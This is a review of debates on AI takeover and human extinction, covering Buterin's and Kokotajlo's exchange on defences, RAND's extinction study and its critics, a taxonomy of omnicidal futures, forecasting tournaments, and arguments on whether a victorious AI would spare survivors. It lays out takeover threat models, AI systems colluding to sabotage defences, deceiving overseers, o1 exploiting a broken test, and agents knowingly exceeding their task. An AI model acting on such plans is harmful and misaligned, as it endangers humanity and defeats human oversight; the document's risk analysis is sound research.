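Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that humans would have much better defences than these studies suggest. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) responds to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, mostly with biological weapons. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI astonishing new powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

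He roughly estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut it by a factor of 18. He gives a range of about 10 to 20 and says a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But stopping measles would take a reduction near the top of that range. By the usual estimates, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so after a tenfold reduction each case would still cause more than one new case, and the disease would keep spreading.

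Buterin admits that he is also more hopeful about cybersecurity than most experts. If only an attacker had a superhuman tool for finding software flaws, the attacker would find many. But if everyone had such tools, programmers could find the flaws in essential systems before release. Like LeCun, he thinks AI assistants could protect people from manipulation, and he wants them to be loyal to their users and run on the users' own devices. If getting everyone to use them proved too hard, protecting politicians, civil servants and programmers might be enough.

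His argument holds only if the leading AI does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot disable every country's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that people stop trying to defend themselves.

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that humans would win easily. This fits Fearon's bargaining model, in which good defences lower the AI's chance of winning and raise its costs. If they cut its chance from 0.99 to 0.7 and raised its costs from 0.01 to 0.1, the most that humans could get in a settlement would rise from 2% to 40%. Deterrence would still be weak against an AI that already expected people to shut it down.

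Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead writer, replied on the forum LessWrong that there might be no trustworthy AI to build these defences (Kokotajlo 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, and he thinks a defender whose AI was six months behind would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would have to produce an AI that was on humanity's side, and he expects the extra work this requires to delay that company by more than three months.

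Good defences might also be too narrow. Kokotajlo notes that France could protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker and still lose to an army of robots from American and Chinese factories. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski adds that AI systems would be designing the defences. If the best systems were cooperating against humans, they could supply defences that didn't work.

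Tom Davidson, another researcher, was more hopeful, noting that an attacker also needs years to build factories and machines, so a six-month delay might not be fatal. He suggested that human experts could independently list the most promising defences, then compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant, since a company can neglect a good safety measure for innocent reasons.

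Humans might also divide the AI systems by offering one of them a reward for exposing the others. Davidson thinks people have an advantage because they can make promises through courts and other institutions that people already respect, while AI systems plotting a rebellion have to rely on fellow lawbreakers. The researcher Lukas Finnveden thinks such deals are worth trying, but he doubts that people would offer enough or could judge which AI was telling the truth if several accused each other.

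Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether at least one nearly equal AI would be trustworthy and whether humans could recognise it. People would also have to build the defences in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before they became a problem. The Hugging Face attack supports his point, because OpenAI had a monitoring system but was not running it at the time.

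Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, perhaps closer to a war than to a single biological strike. He also agreed with Buterin that relying on one dominant AI would be dangerous. Buterin would put more effort into making people and buildings hard to attack, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system. But Kokotajlo compares this to giving everyone body armour rather than having police catch murderers, and thinks the most powerful AI systems must be safe.

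### Hardening infrastructure

Humanity would not need to find a trustworthy AI if it had defences that worked against an attacker of any intelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, look for such defences in the mathematical and physical limits on every agent. One example is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which the sender and receiver use only once. Without the key, the encrypted text fits every message of that length equally well, so greater intelligence does not help an eavesdropper.

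The key still has to stay secret, and an AI might persuade someone to reveal it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to approve an important action. If five people had to approve, and an AI had an independent 20% chance of persuading each one, its chance of persuading all five would be 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If its chance with each person were 90%, its chance with all five would be 59%. The people might also make the same mistake for the same reason, which would make the rule less effective than the first calculation suggests. But each failed attempt could expose the AI, so the rule helps even when the AI still has a good chance of succeeding.

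The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, welcomed the project but thought RAND had underestimated the difficulty. Its reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that human attackers have already defeated some of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached equipment that was not connected to the internet. The reply also mentions Yudkowsky's informal experiments, in which he played an AI and often talked a human guard into releasing it, though some guards refused.

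The larger problem is the number of things to protect. The Observatory describes a scenario in which an AI kills 1% of humanity and frightens the rest into submission. To prevent that, governments would have to secure weapons, food, water, nuclear power stations, self-driving cars and much else. This would take years, and governments would not have that long if AI improved very quickly. An AI that made a discovery comparable to the atomic bomb might not need to attack any of the protected systems.

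Hardening would still have an important advantage over making one company's AI safe, because it would protect against dangerous AI from any source, including a model that a criminal had downloaded. The Observatory would start by giving fewer people access to the most dangerous weapons and to the controls of vital infrastructure, and by requiring more people to approve their use.

Mathematical guarantees cover only part of this task. A one-time pad can hide a message perfectly, but a power grid has to respond to commands and changing demand, and its operators can make mistakes. Manual controls and spare equipment can't keep every attacker out, but they would help engineers restore power after an attack and let a government disconnect a suspect AI without causing a blackout. If disconnecting the AI did little harm, officials could act on weaker evidence and therefore sooner.

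## Is there a way to kill every human being?

If an AI got past every defence, humans could no longer stop it, but billions of people might still be alive. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research on what could kill everyone. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the danger or fail to respond to it in time.

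### RAND's extinction study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. Vermeer explains in *Scientific American* that they expected people to be too numerous, too dispersed and too adaptable for an AI to wipe them out with any tool it might have.

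One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so the team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) tried to construct one. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as success. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often regard as threats to human existence.

An AI might bring about a nuclear war by using a role a government gave it in launch decisions, by deceiving the people who make those decisions, or by breaking into the control systems. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the RAND team found no plausible way for such a war to end in extinction. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. If an AI spread them evenly over the world's land, each would have to cover about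 12,500 square kilometres, an area larger than Lebanon. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and that burning cities and forests would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

In a nuclear war, famine would kill more people than the explosions. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that scientists disagree about how much soot such a war would send into the upper atmosphere and how badly harvests would fail. One team estimated that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, while another expected much less soot. Even if the first team is right, about three billion people would survive.

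The RAND team worried more about disease. Natural epidemics have devastated populations without wiping them out. By one estimate, diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, whose descendants now number in the tens of millions. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. But Vermeer thinks an engineered disease could in principle kill nearly everyone who caught it, and that an AI could help it reach the whole world quickly. Some communities would still cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

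Other experts are just as divided. According to a 2017 analysis, an engineered disease is extremely unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from one at 1 in 30 over the coming century, but that figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease is most likely to contribute to extinction in combination with something else.

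Vermeer argues that even if an AI sped up ordinary climate change, people could move toward the poles, where some places would still be habitable. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He says an amount of these gases weighing less than the plastic people make each year would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The team called this a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

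An AI that tried to heat the planet with greenhouse gases would have to hide an enormous industry. In 2018 scientists noticed unexpected emissions of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China, though the emissions were a tiny fraction of the amount Vermeer has in mind. Even the surface waters of the oceans take decades to warm fully after a rise in greenhouse gases, so people would have some time to respond if they still controlled enough of the world.

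Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could cause extinction by accident. He opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger, because people care about the benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for new diseases and invest in AI safety research. These measures would also reduce other risks.

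The team's method could refute their hypothesis but not confirm it, because a much better scientist might find a sure route to extinction where three people studying known dangers did not. But any new weapon would still have to reach people who live almost everywhere and will hide once they know that something is killing them, which is the problem the team kept encountering.

### The arithmetic of survivors

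Suppose that a share *r* of the world's 8 billion people catch a disease and a share *d* of those people die. The number of survivors is then

8 billion × (1 − *r* × *d*).

If a pathogen infects all 8 billion people and kills 99.99% of them, 800,000 survive. The same number survive if it kills everyone it infects but 0.01% of people never catch it. If it infects 99.99% of people and kills 99.99% of those infected, about 1.6 million survive.

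| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

Civilisation would collapse well before the bottom of this table. The difference between the first row and the last would hardly matter to an AI that only wanted to stop people from interfering, but it could determine whether the species survives. Vermeer says that a population of a few thousand could eventually revive humanity.

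Some historical evidence supports this. Genetic studies suggest that the Māori descend from perhaps a few hundred people who settled New Zealand about 700 years ago. Those settlers brought crops and tools and knew how to farm and fish. Survivors of a catastrophe might have none of these advantages, or might live on land that no longer produced food.

Humanity's chances also depend on where the survivors are. If a disease spared one person in 10,000 at random, a city of a million people would have about a hundred survivors, many of them too young, old or ill to look after themselves. A hundred people who had escaped infection on a remote island would still have their families, boats and gardens. The islanders would have a much better chance of surviving, so the number of survivors alone can overstate or understate how safe humanity is.

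An attacker could also use several methods. If two attacks each left one person in 10,000 alive, and surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, only about 80 people in the world would live through both. In reality the two would be linked, because people living somewhere remote would often escape both. The RAND team accepted that a capable attacker would probably combine methods, and that each method would then not need to be as close to perfect. They also warned, in a passage that The Sociable quotes, that a surviving population large enough to recover could still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

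### Four abilities

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

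The last item is on the list because the first attack would not kill everyone. The team expected that as people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would shut down, while isolated communities would survive. If the AI stopped running then, it could not go after the survivors. What an AI would need to keep running is a large question in itself.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. Governments could watch for some of these abilities by finding out how many weapons and factories AI systems control, and whether machines could run a power station or a mine without staff. An AI's objectives are much harder to check, especially if the AI is good at deception.

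### If the AI is already in control

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory objects that nothing would limit a future AI to the three methods RAND analysed, and that the RAND team was trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than they were.

The Observatory's main argument is that an AI would take power first and could cause extinction afterwards. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody in the territory they want. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.013% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The Observatory expects an AI to take over in a similar way, by showing its strength and destroying enough of its opponents' ability to resist. The AI could also use propaganda to weaken people's will to fight, and hire people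 to do whatever it could not do itself. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

Rotterdam shows how few deaths it can take to end organised resistance, but the Dutch were already facing a successful invasion, and most of them could expect to live through an occupation. People who thought surrender meant death would have much more reason to keep fighting, so an AI that planned to kill everyone would have to hide its plan. Allied armies from outside the country ended the occupation five years later, but if an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no outside army to end its rule.

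One reader of the reply objected that RAND had deliberately asked a narrow question, about techniques that could kill everyone, and that the Observatory was unfairly changing the question. The reader also asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that control over people makes killing much easier, because a ruler can order some subjects to kill others, or have a small group build weapons without telling them the true purpose. It added that many genocides needed little technology.

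The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether the AI would already have lasting control when it set out to kill everyone. Vermeer and his colleagues imagine an AI attacking people who can still hide, fight back and cut off its power, while the Observatory imagines one that nobody can resist. Such an AI would already control the weapons and factories on RAND's list and would need little secrecy. It would still need to be able to run without humans by the time the last of them died.

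Both could be right, because they consider different cases. If the Observatory is right, an AI that had taken control would already have overcome most of the difficulty of causing human extinction. An AI that attacked without being able to take control would still face all the obstacles RAND describes.

Unlimited time also changes the arithmetic of survivors. Suppose that 1,000 communities are in hiding, and that each year the AI has a 1% chance of finding any one of them. About 366 would remain after a century and about 7 after five centuries. After a thousand years there would be only a 4% chance that even one was left. (The calculation assumes that the communities never found new ones. If each of them founded another every 50 years on average, they would multiply faster than the AI found them, although a growing population would also be easier to find.)

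An AI might not have to look for survivors, because the waste heat that MIRI warns of would reach every refuge. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an AISafety.info answer for general readers, adds that an AI's industry could grow exponentially and double much faster than human industry does.

An industry whose waste heat equalled a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would probably make the planet uninhabitable. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, so the industry would use roughly 600 times as much energy as people do today. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little more than nine years. At 3% growth a year, it would take more than two centuries. Most of the energy would have to come from a source such as nuclear fusion, because the sunlight that solar panels collect would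 largely have warmed the Earth anyway.

This would kill people on islands and in bunkers as surely as people in cities, without the AI having to target them. It requires an AI that fully controls the planet and cares too little about human life to leave room for it. AISafety.info states these assumptions and acknowledges that an AI that cared about people even slightly might let some live.

### Other ways for nearly everyone to die

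RAND and the Observatory both concentrate on an AI that sets out to kill. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, describes several ways AI could lead to the same result even if no AI sets out to kill. It defines an omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans, classifies omnicides by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and illustrates each category with an invented story.

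| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over most work and then politics. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farms because they are more profitable, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries guard their borders with millions of armed drones that retaliate automatically. Small violations escalate into a world war that political leaders cannot stop. |
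| Institutions | Robotics companies with their own mines, factories and drones go to war with governments. One company releases a deadly disease and tries to use its vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails. |
| Individuals | Small groups that want humanity to die rehearse a worldwide attack in realistic simulations, then carry it out. |
| AI systems | Two AI systems seize the internet and many robots. People who accept their rule defeat people who don't. The AI systems later build an economy that needs no humans and use the survivors as raw material. |

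Someone who means to kill only some people but kills nearly everyone still counts as having intended to kill, much as a court can treat the unintended victims of a murderer's attack as murdered. Critch and Tsimerman point out that their five categories cover every possible case, but this follows from how they defined the categories and doesn't show that any of the stories is likely. They give no probabilities, propose no remedies, and leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

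In the drone story, the AI systems follow rules that people gave them, and in the company story, people decide to release the disease. Neither scenario requires a misaligned superintelligence. Aligning AI perfectly with its owners' wishes would not prevent them, because the owners themselves want to fight.

The story in which nobody intends to kill is harder to reconcile with RAND's finding that extinction needs a deliberate effort. RAND studied weapons and gases that nobody would release on such a scale by mistake, whereas farmland could disappear through many ordinary business decisions. People with votes, money or armies would stop those decisions long before they starved. But in the story people have already lost all three, and machines kill the few who revolt, so this is another case in which humans lose control before they die.

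Most of the stories also stop short of extinction by RAND's standard. The war between drones kills "almost all" humans, and the company's disease kills most of them. If "almost all" means 99%, 80 million people are still alive. Only the story about AI systems clearly continues until nobody is left. It follows the order the Observatory describes, in which the AI systems win a war, rule for some time, and kill the remaining people when they no longer need them.

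### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The difficulty of reaching everyone has also influenced estimates of the probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and disease, made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The Institute paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

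Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the Institute rewarded participants on distant questions for correctly predicting what the others would say. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, which would mean that 99.99994% of 8 billion people had died. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
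|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

Participants who doubted that AI would cause extinction often argued that killing all but 5,000 people is "incredibly difficult", as one team's summary put it. Another team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and some 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes. They would pose no threat to an AI trying to avoid being switched off. The forecasts reflect this argument. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than five times the chance they gave extinction.

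Like RAND's analysis, the argument is most convincing for an AI that attacks from a weak position and stops once its enemies are helpless, and much less convincing for one that goes on to transform the planet. The 2100 deadline also lowers the figures, since an AI that took over in 2090 might need more than ten years to reach everyone.

Part of the low estimate came from doubts that sufficiently powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that AGI existed by 2070. Superforecasters and AI experts then thought extinction more likely, but both groups still thought humanity would probably survive. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and was 3% for 2200. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%, and was 7% for 2200.

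Participants made their last changes to these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what had happened by the middle of 2025. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

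This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. They and the superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of any long-term risk. Faster progress in AI is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than the superforecasters did, and they gave a higher risk of extinction if AGI came sooner, but this progress isn't evidence about how hard it would be to kill people in the Sahara.

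Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI was better than the experts'. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%, so survival is only about 1.03 times as likely on the first estimate as on the second. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would have little reason to favor one afterward.

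There are other reasons to doubt these estimates. When the Institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% if people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. Nobody knows how large this effect would have been among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. About half the experts also dropped out of the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

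Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organisers had hoped discussion would bring the groups together, since one had the knowledge and the other the forecasting skill. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together AI sceptics and people worried about AI to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They were closer when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, with a median of 30% among the sceptics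 and 40% among the worried group.

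## Would a victorious AI have reason to kill everyone?

MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence that had defeated humanity might go on to kill the survivors. The survivors could still resist or build a rival AI. They use land, water and sunlight that the AI could use for something else. And the AI's industry could make the Earth uninhabitable even if people posed no threat.

### Preventing resistance or a rival AI

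Humans would pose little direct threat to a superintelligence that had defeated them. But Soares (2023) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious opponent. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch every secret attempt to build one.

This gives the AI a reason to take away people's computers and chip factories, but not necessarily to kill them. After the Second World War, American troops destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines for research in nuclear physics, but left the physicists alive. One reader of Soares's essay doubted that 8 billion people without modern technology could build a superintelligence any time soon. The reader added that most people depend on global supply chains, so losing that technology might be as bad for them as being deliberately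 killed, though farming villages and hunters could survive the loss.

An AI in secure control would also have the resources to guard people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, argued in a reply to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce its risk of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that had barely won might not be able to guard billions of people, and it might kill many of them to make the rest give in. The motive to kill people for security is therefore most dangerous during the takeover and shortly afterwards.

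### Taking the resources people live on

Plants and animals are a store of energy. Soares recalls that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he has not checked the figure for years. It is roughly right for land. Burning all living things would release about 2 × 10^22 joules, or 30 years of humanity's present energy use. But the Sun gives off that much in about 50 millionths of a second, so the energy would matter only to an AI that wanted energy quickly. Soares replies that an indifferent AI would take the energy from both living things and the Sun, because an early boost might let its spacecraft reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe put them out of range.

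Sunlight would be worth much more to an AI. It could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and the Earth would freeze. Yudkowsky disagrees with people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would not give up even a tiny share of the Sun's light for something it didn't want. The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, yet Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

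An AI with modest aims might be content with a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such a system, because AI that works harder on difficult problems earns more money. As an example of an AI working hard, he cites one of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found another weakness, started the program itself and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one to do its work. He also argues that an AI with a hundred different wants would probably have at least one that more energy would always help satisfy.

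This is a good argument that if people kept building new AI systems, at least one would want the Sun's whole output. It is weaker as an argument about the system that wins, since an AI with limited wants could use its victory to stop anyone from building a more ambitious one.

If an AI took all the farmland or sunlight, people would starve or freeze unless it fed and sheltered them. An AI that wanted these resources could therefore cause human extinction without hunting anyone, even though disarmed people would be no obstacle to it.

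### Industry that makes the Earth uninhabitable

MIRI thinks an indifferent superintelligence could kill everyone as a side effect of rapid industrial growth, because waste heat and other by-products could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. MIRI compares people in this situation to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy even though they have nothing against it and gain nothing from its death.

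Christiano also considers industrial by-products a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere, as does Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably through such by-products.

Any AI that expanded quickly on Earth would endanger people, even if they posed no threat to it. It could avoid this by building more slowly, moving its industry into space or putting people in shelters. People's survival would depend on whether it was willing to accept the delay or extra work.

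### What it would cost to spare people

Sparing people would permanently take some resources from the AI and might also delay its expansion. The permanent loss is very small. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing food takes far more light than that, but still much less than the Earth receives. If the AI expected to use billions of galaxies, it would lose almost nothing even by leaving the Earth all its sunlight.

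Delay would cost more. Light leaving the Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years, because the universe is expanding. That distance shrinks by about one light-year every year. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a year's delay costs the AI about

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10

of everything it could ever reach, or one part in 5.5 billion. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano's guess is also closer to a month than a year. An AI willing to give up one part in a billion of its resources could afford more than five years of delay.

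This calculation assumes that the AI is patient and has no rivals. If it cared more about the near future, or was racing another AI to claim resources, it could lose far more from a short delay.

| The AI's situation | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, no rivals | 1 part in 66 billion | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| Values each year 5% less than the one before | 0.4% | 5% |
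| Racing an equal rival that does not delay | 2.9% | 33% |

Each figure is a share of what the AI would otherwise gain. The last row assumes that two AIs each double their industry every year and eventually divide all resources in proportion to the size of their industries. A year's delay would leave one AI with half as much industry as the other, so it would get a third of the resources instead of half.

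An AI willing to give up a billionth of its gains to keep people alive would spare them in the first case but not in the others. An impatient AI willing to give up a thousandth would still refuse a month's delay, because the delay would reduce its gains by four times that much. In the race, an AI would have to be willing to give up about 3%.

The AI could also keep people alive using fewer resources. Greenblatt mentions keeping them in a shelter while industry boils the oceans, or scanning their brains and running them as software, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. He adds that impatient AI systems are less likely to take over, since they would gain less from a victory that took years and might prefer a deal with humans.

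Christiano thinks that a conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. One AI might seize the resources humans need to survive because a delay of a few days could make it lose the war. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, the winner would be in the situation described in the table's first row, where it would give up the least by sparing people.

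### Would the AI care slightly about people?

When keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources, a very weak preference for doing so could be enough. Christiano argues that an AI is quite likely to have such a preference. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity would spend more than that on almost any goal, including preserving the environment, helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. He expects training to give an AI a messy collection of preferences, and sees many ways one of them could concern the civilisation that created it. He therefore finds it hard to be confident that an AI would not care at all.

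Humans are the only highly intelligent minds available for comparison, and Christiano estimates that they devote well over a millionth of their concern to weaker creatures. Anyone confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth needs a reason to expect it to be at least a million times less kind than humans. Christiano adds that developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being considerate, so their training may favour kindness more than human evolution did.

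Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it became a superintelligence, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But with enough power, it might replace people with a version that better suited its preferences. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but end up removing the suffering of wild animals, leaving something very different from nature.

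Soares doesn't think today's language models count against his view, even though they seem to care about humans. He argues that a model's ability to predict how a caring person would sound is little evidence that it cares. Even if it did care, he would expect it to value things that accompany human welfare under ordinary conditions, rather than welfare itself. A very powerful AI could produce those things without benefiting humans.

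Christiano replied that people who want to help a weaker creature usually notice if it objects and try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human values to learn that people did not want to die. This seems a strong reply to the idea that any flaw in the AI's concern would be fatal. But it doesn't apply if the AI never valued what people wanted, and valued only smiling faces or polite conversation.

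Human behaviour also shows that a weak concern may achieve little when it conflicts with a stronger desire. People pay for nature reserves and animal shelters, but they also kill about 80 billion land animals for food each year. Many of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that they were exceeding their task, and then continued. An AI's slight concern for humans could save them if the AI had almost nothing to gain by their deaths, but probably not if it needed their land to win a war.

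### Could others pay the AI to spare people?

An AI that didn't care about humans might still keep them alive if it expected a reward. Greenblatt suggests that it might one day meet aliens who would pay for human survival. It could also save records of people's brains to sell to the aliens, who might later bring those people back. Soares finds this plausible but considers it a poor answer to someone who hopes that the AI would leave people alone.

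Some researchers think that the trading partners would never need to meet. In what they call acausal trade, each side does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Christiano gives the example of a civilisation that kept control of its AI and later simulated AI systems that had defeated their makers. It could reward those that treated their makers kindly. An AI that had just won a war could not rule out that it was in such a simulation.

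The AI would not have to think this likely. If it gave the idea a probability of one in a million, and the reward was a thousandth of a universe, the expected gain would be a billionth of a universe. That is more than five times what a patient AI with no rivals would lose by waiting a year.

But the same calculation could justify almost anything. Another simulator might reward the AI for killing people or building golden monuments, and Soares argues that human survival would compete with the many other things that others might reward. There would also have to be surviving civilisations that care about people elsewhere and have something to offer. Soares describes one theory of cooperation without contact as "mumbojumbo", while Christiano thinks Soares has never given a plausible argument against such ideas. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would reason about these possibilities, so they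 are only a weak reason for hope.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In his notes, Greenblatt weighs these considerations and estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about 50% of the people then alive would die on average. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
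|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The AI wants to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because others would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail. The AI might be impatient, caught in a race, or simply never act on such a minor aim, just as large organisations often neglect cheap goals that are unrelated to their main work. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

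0.85 × 0.8 = 68%.

He raises this slightly because he sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, one that makes up more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. Some AI systems also might not want to expand quickly, though one ambitious system among several could start the process. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, and in some of those cases some people survive.

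An AI might want to do something to people because they featured heavily in its training. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their consent, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of it. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific to the people who happened to be alive.

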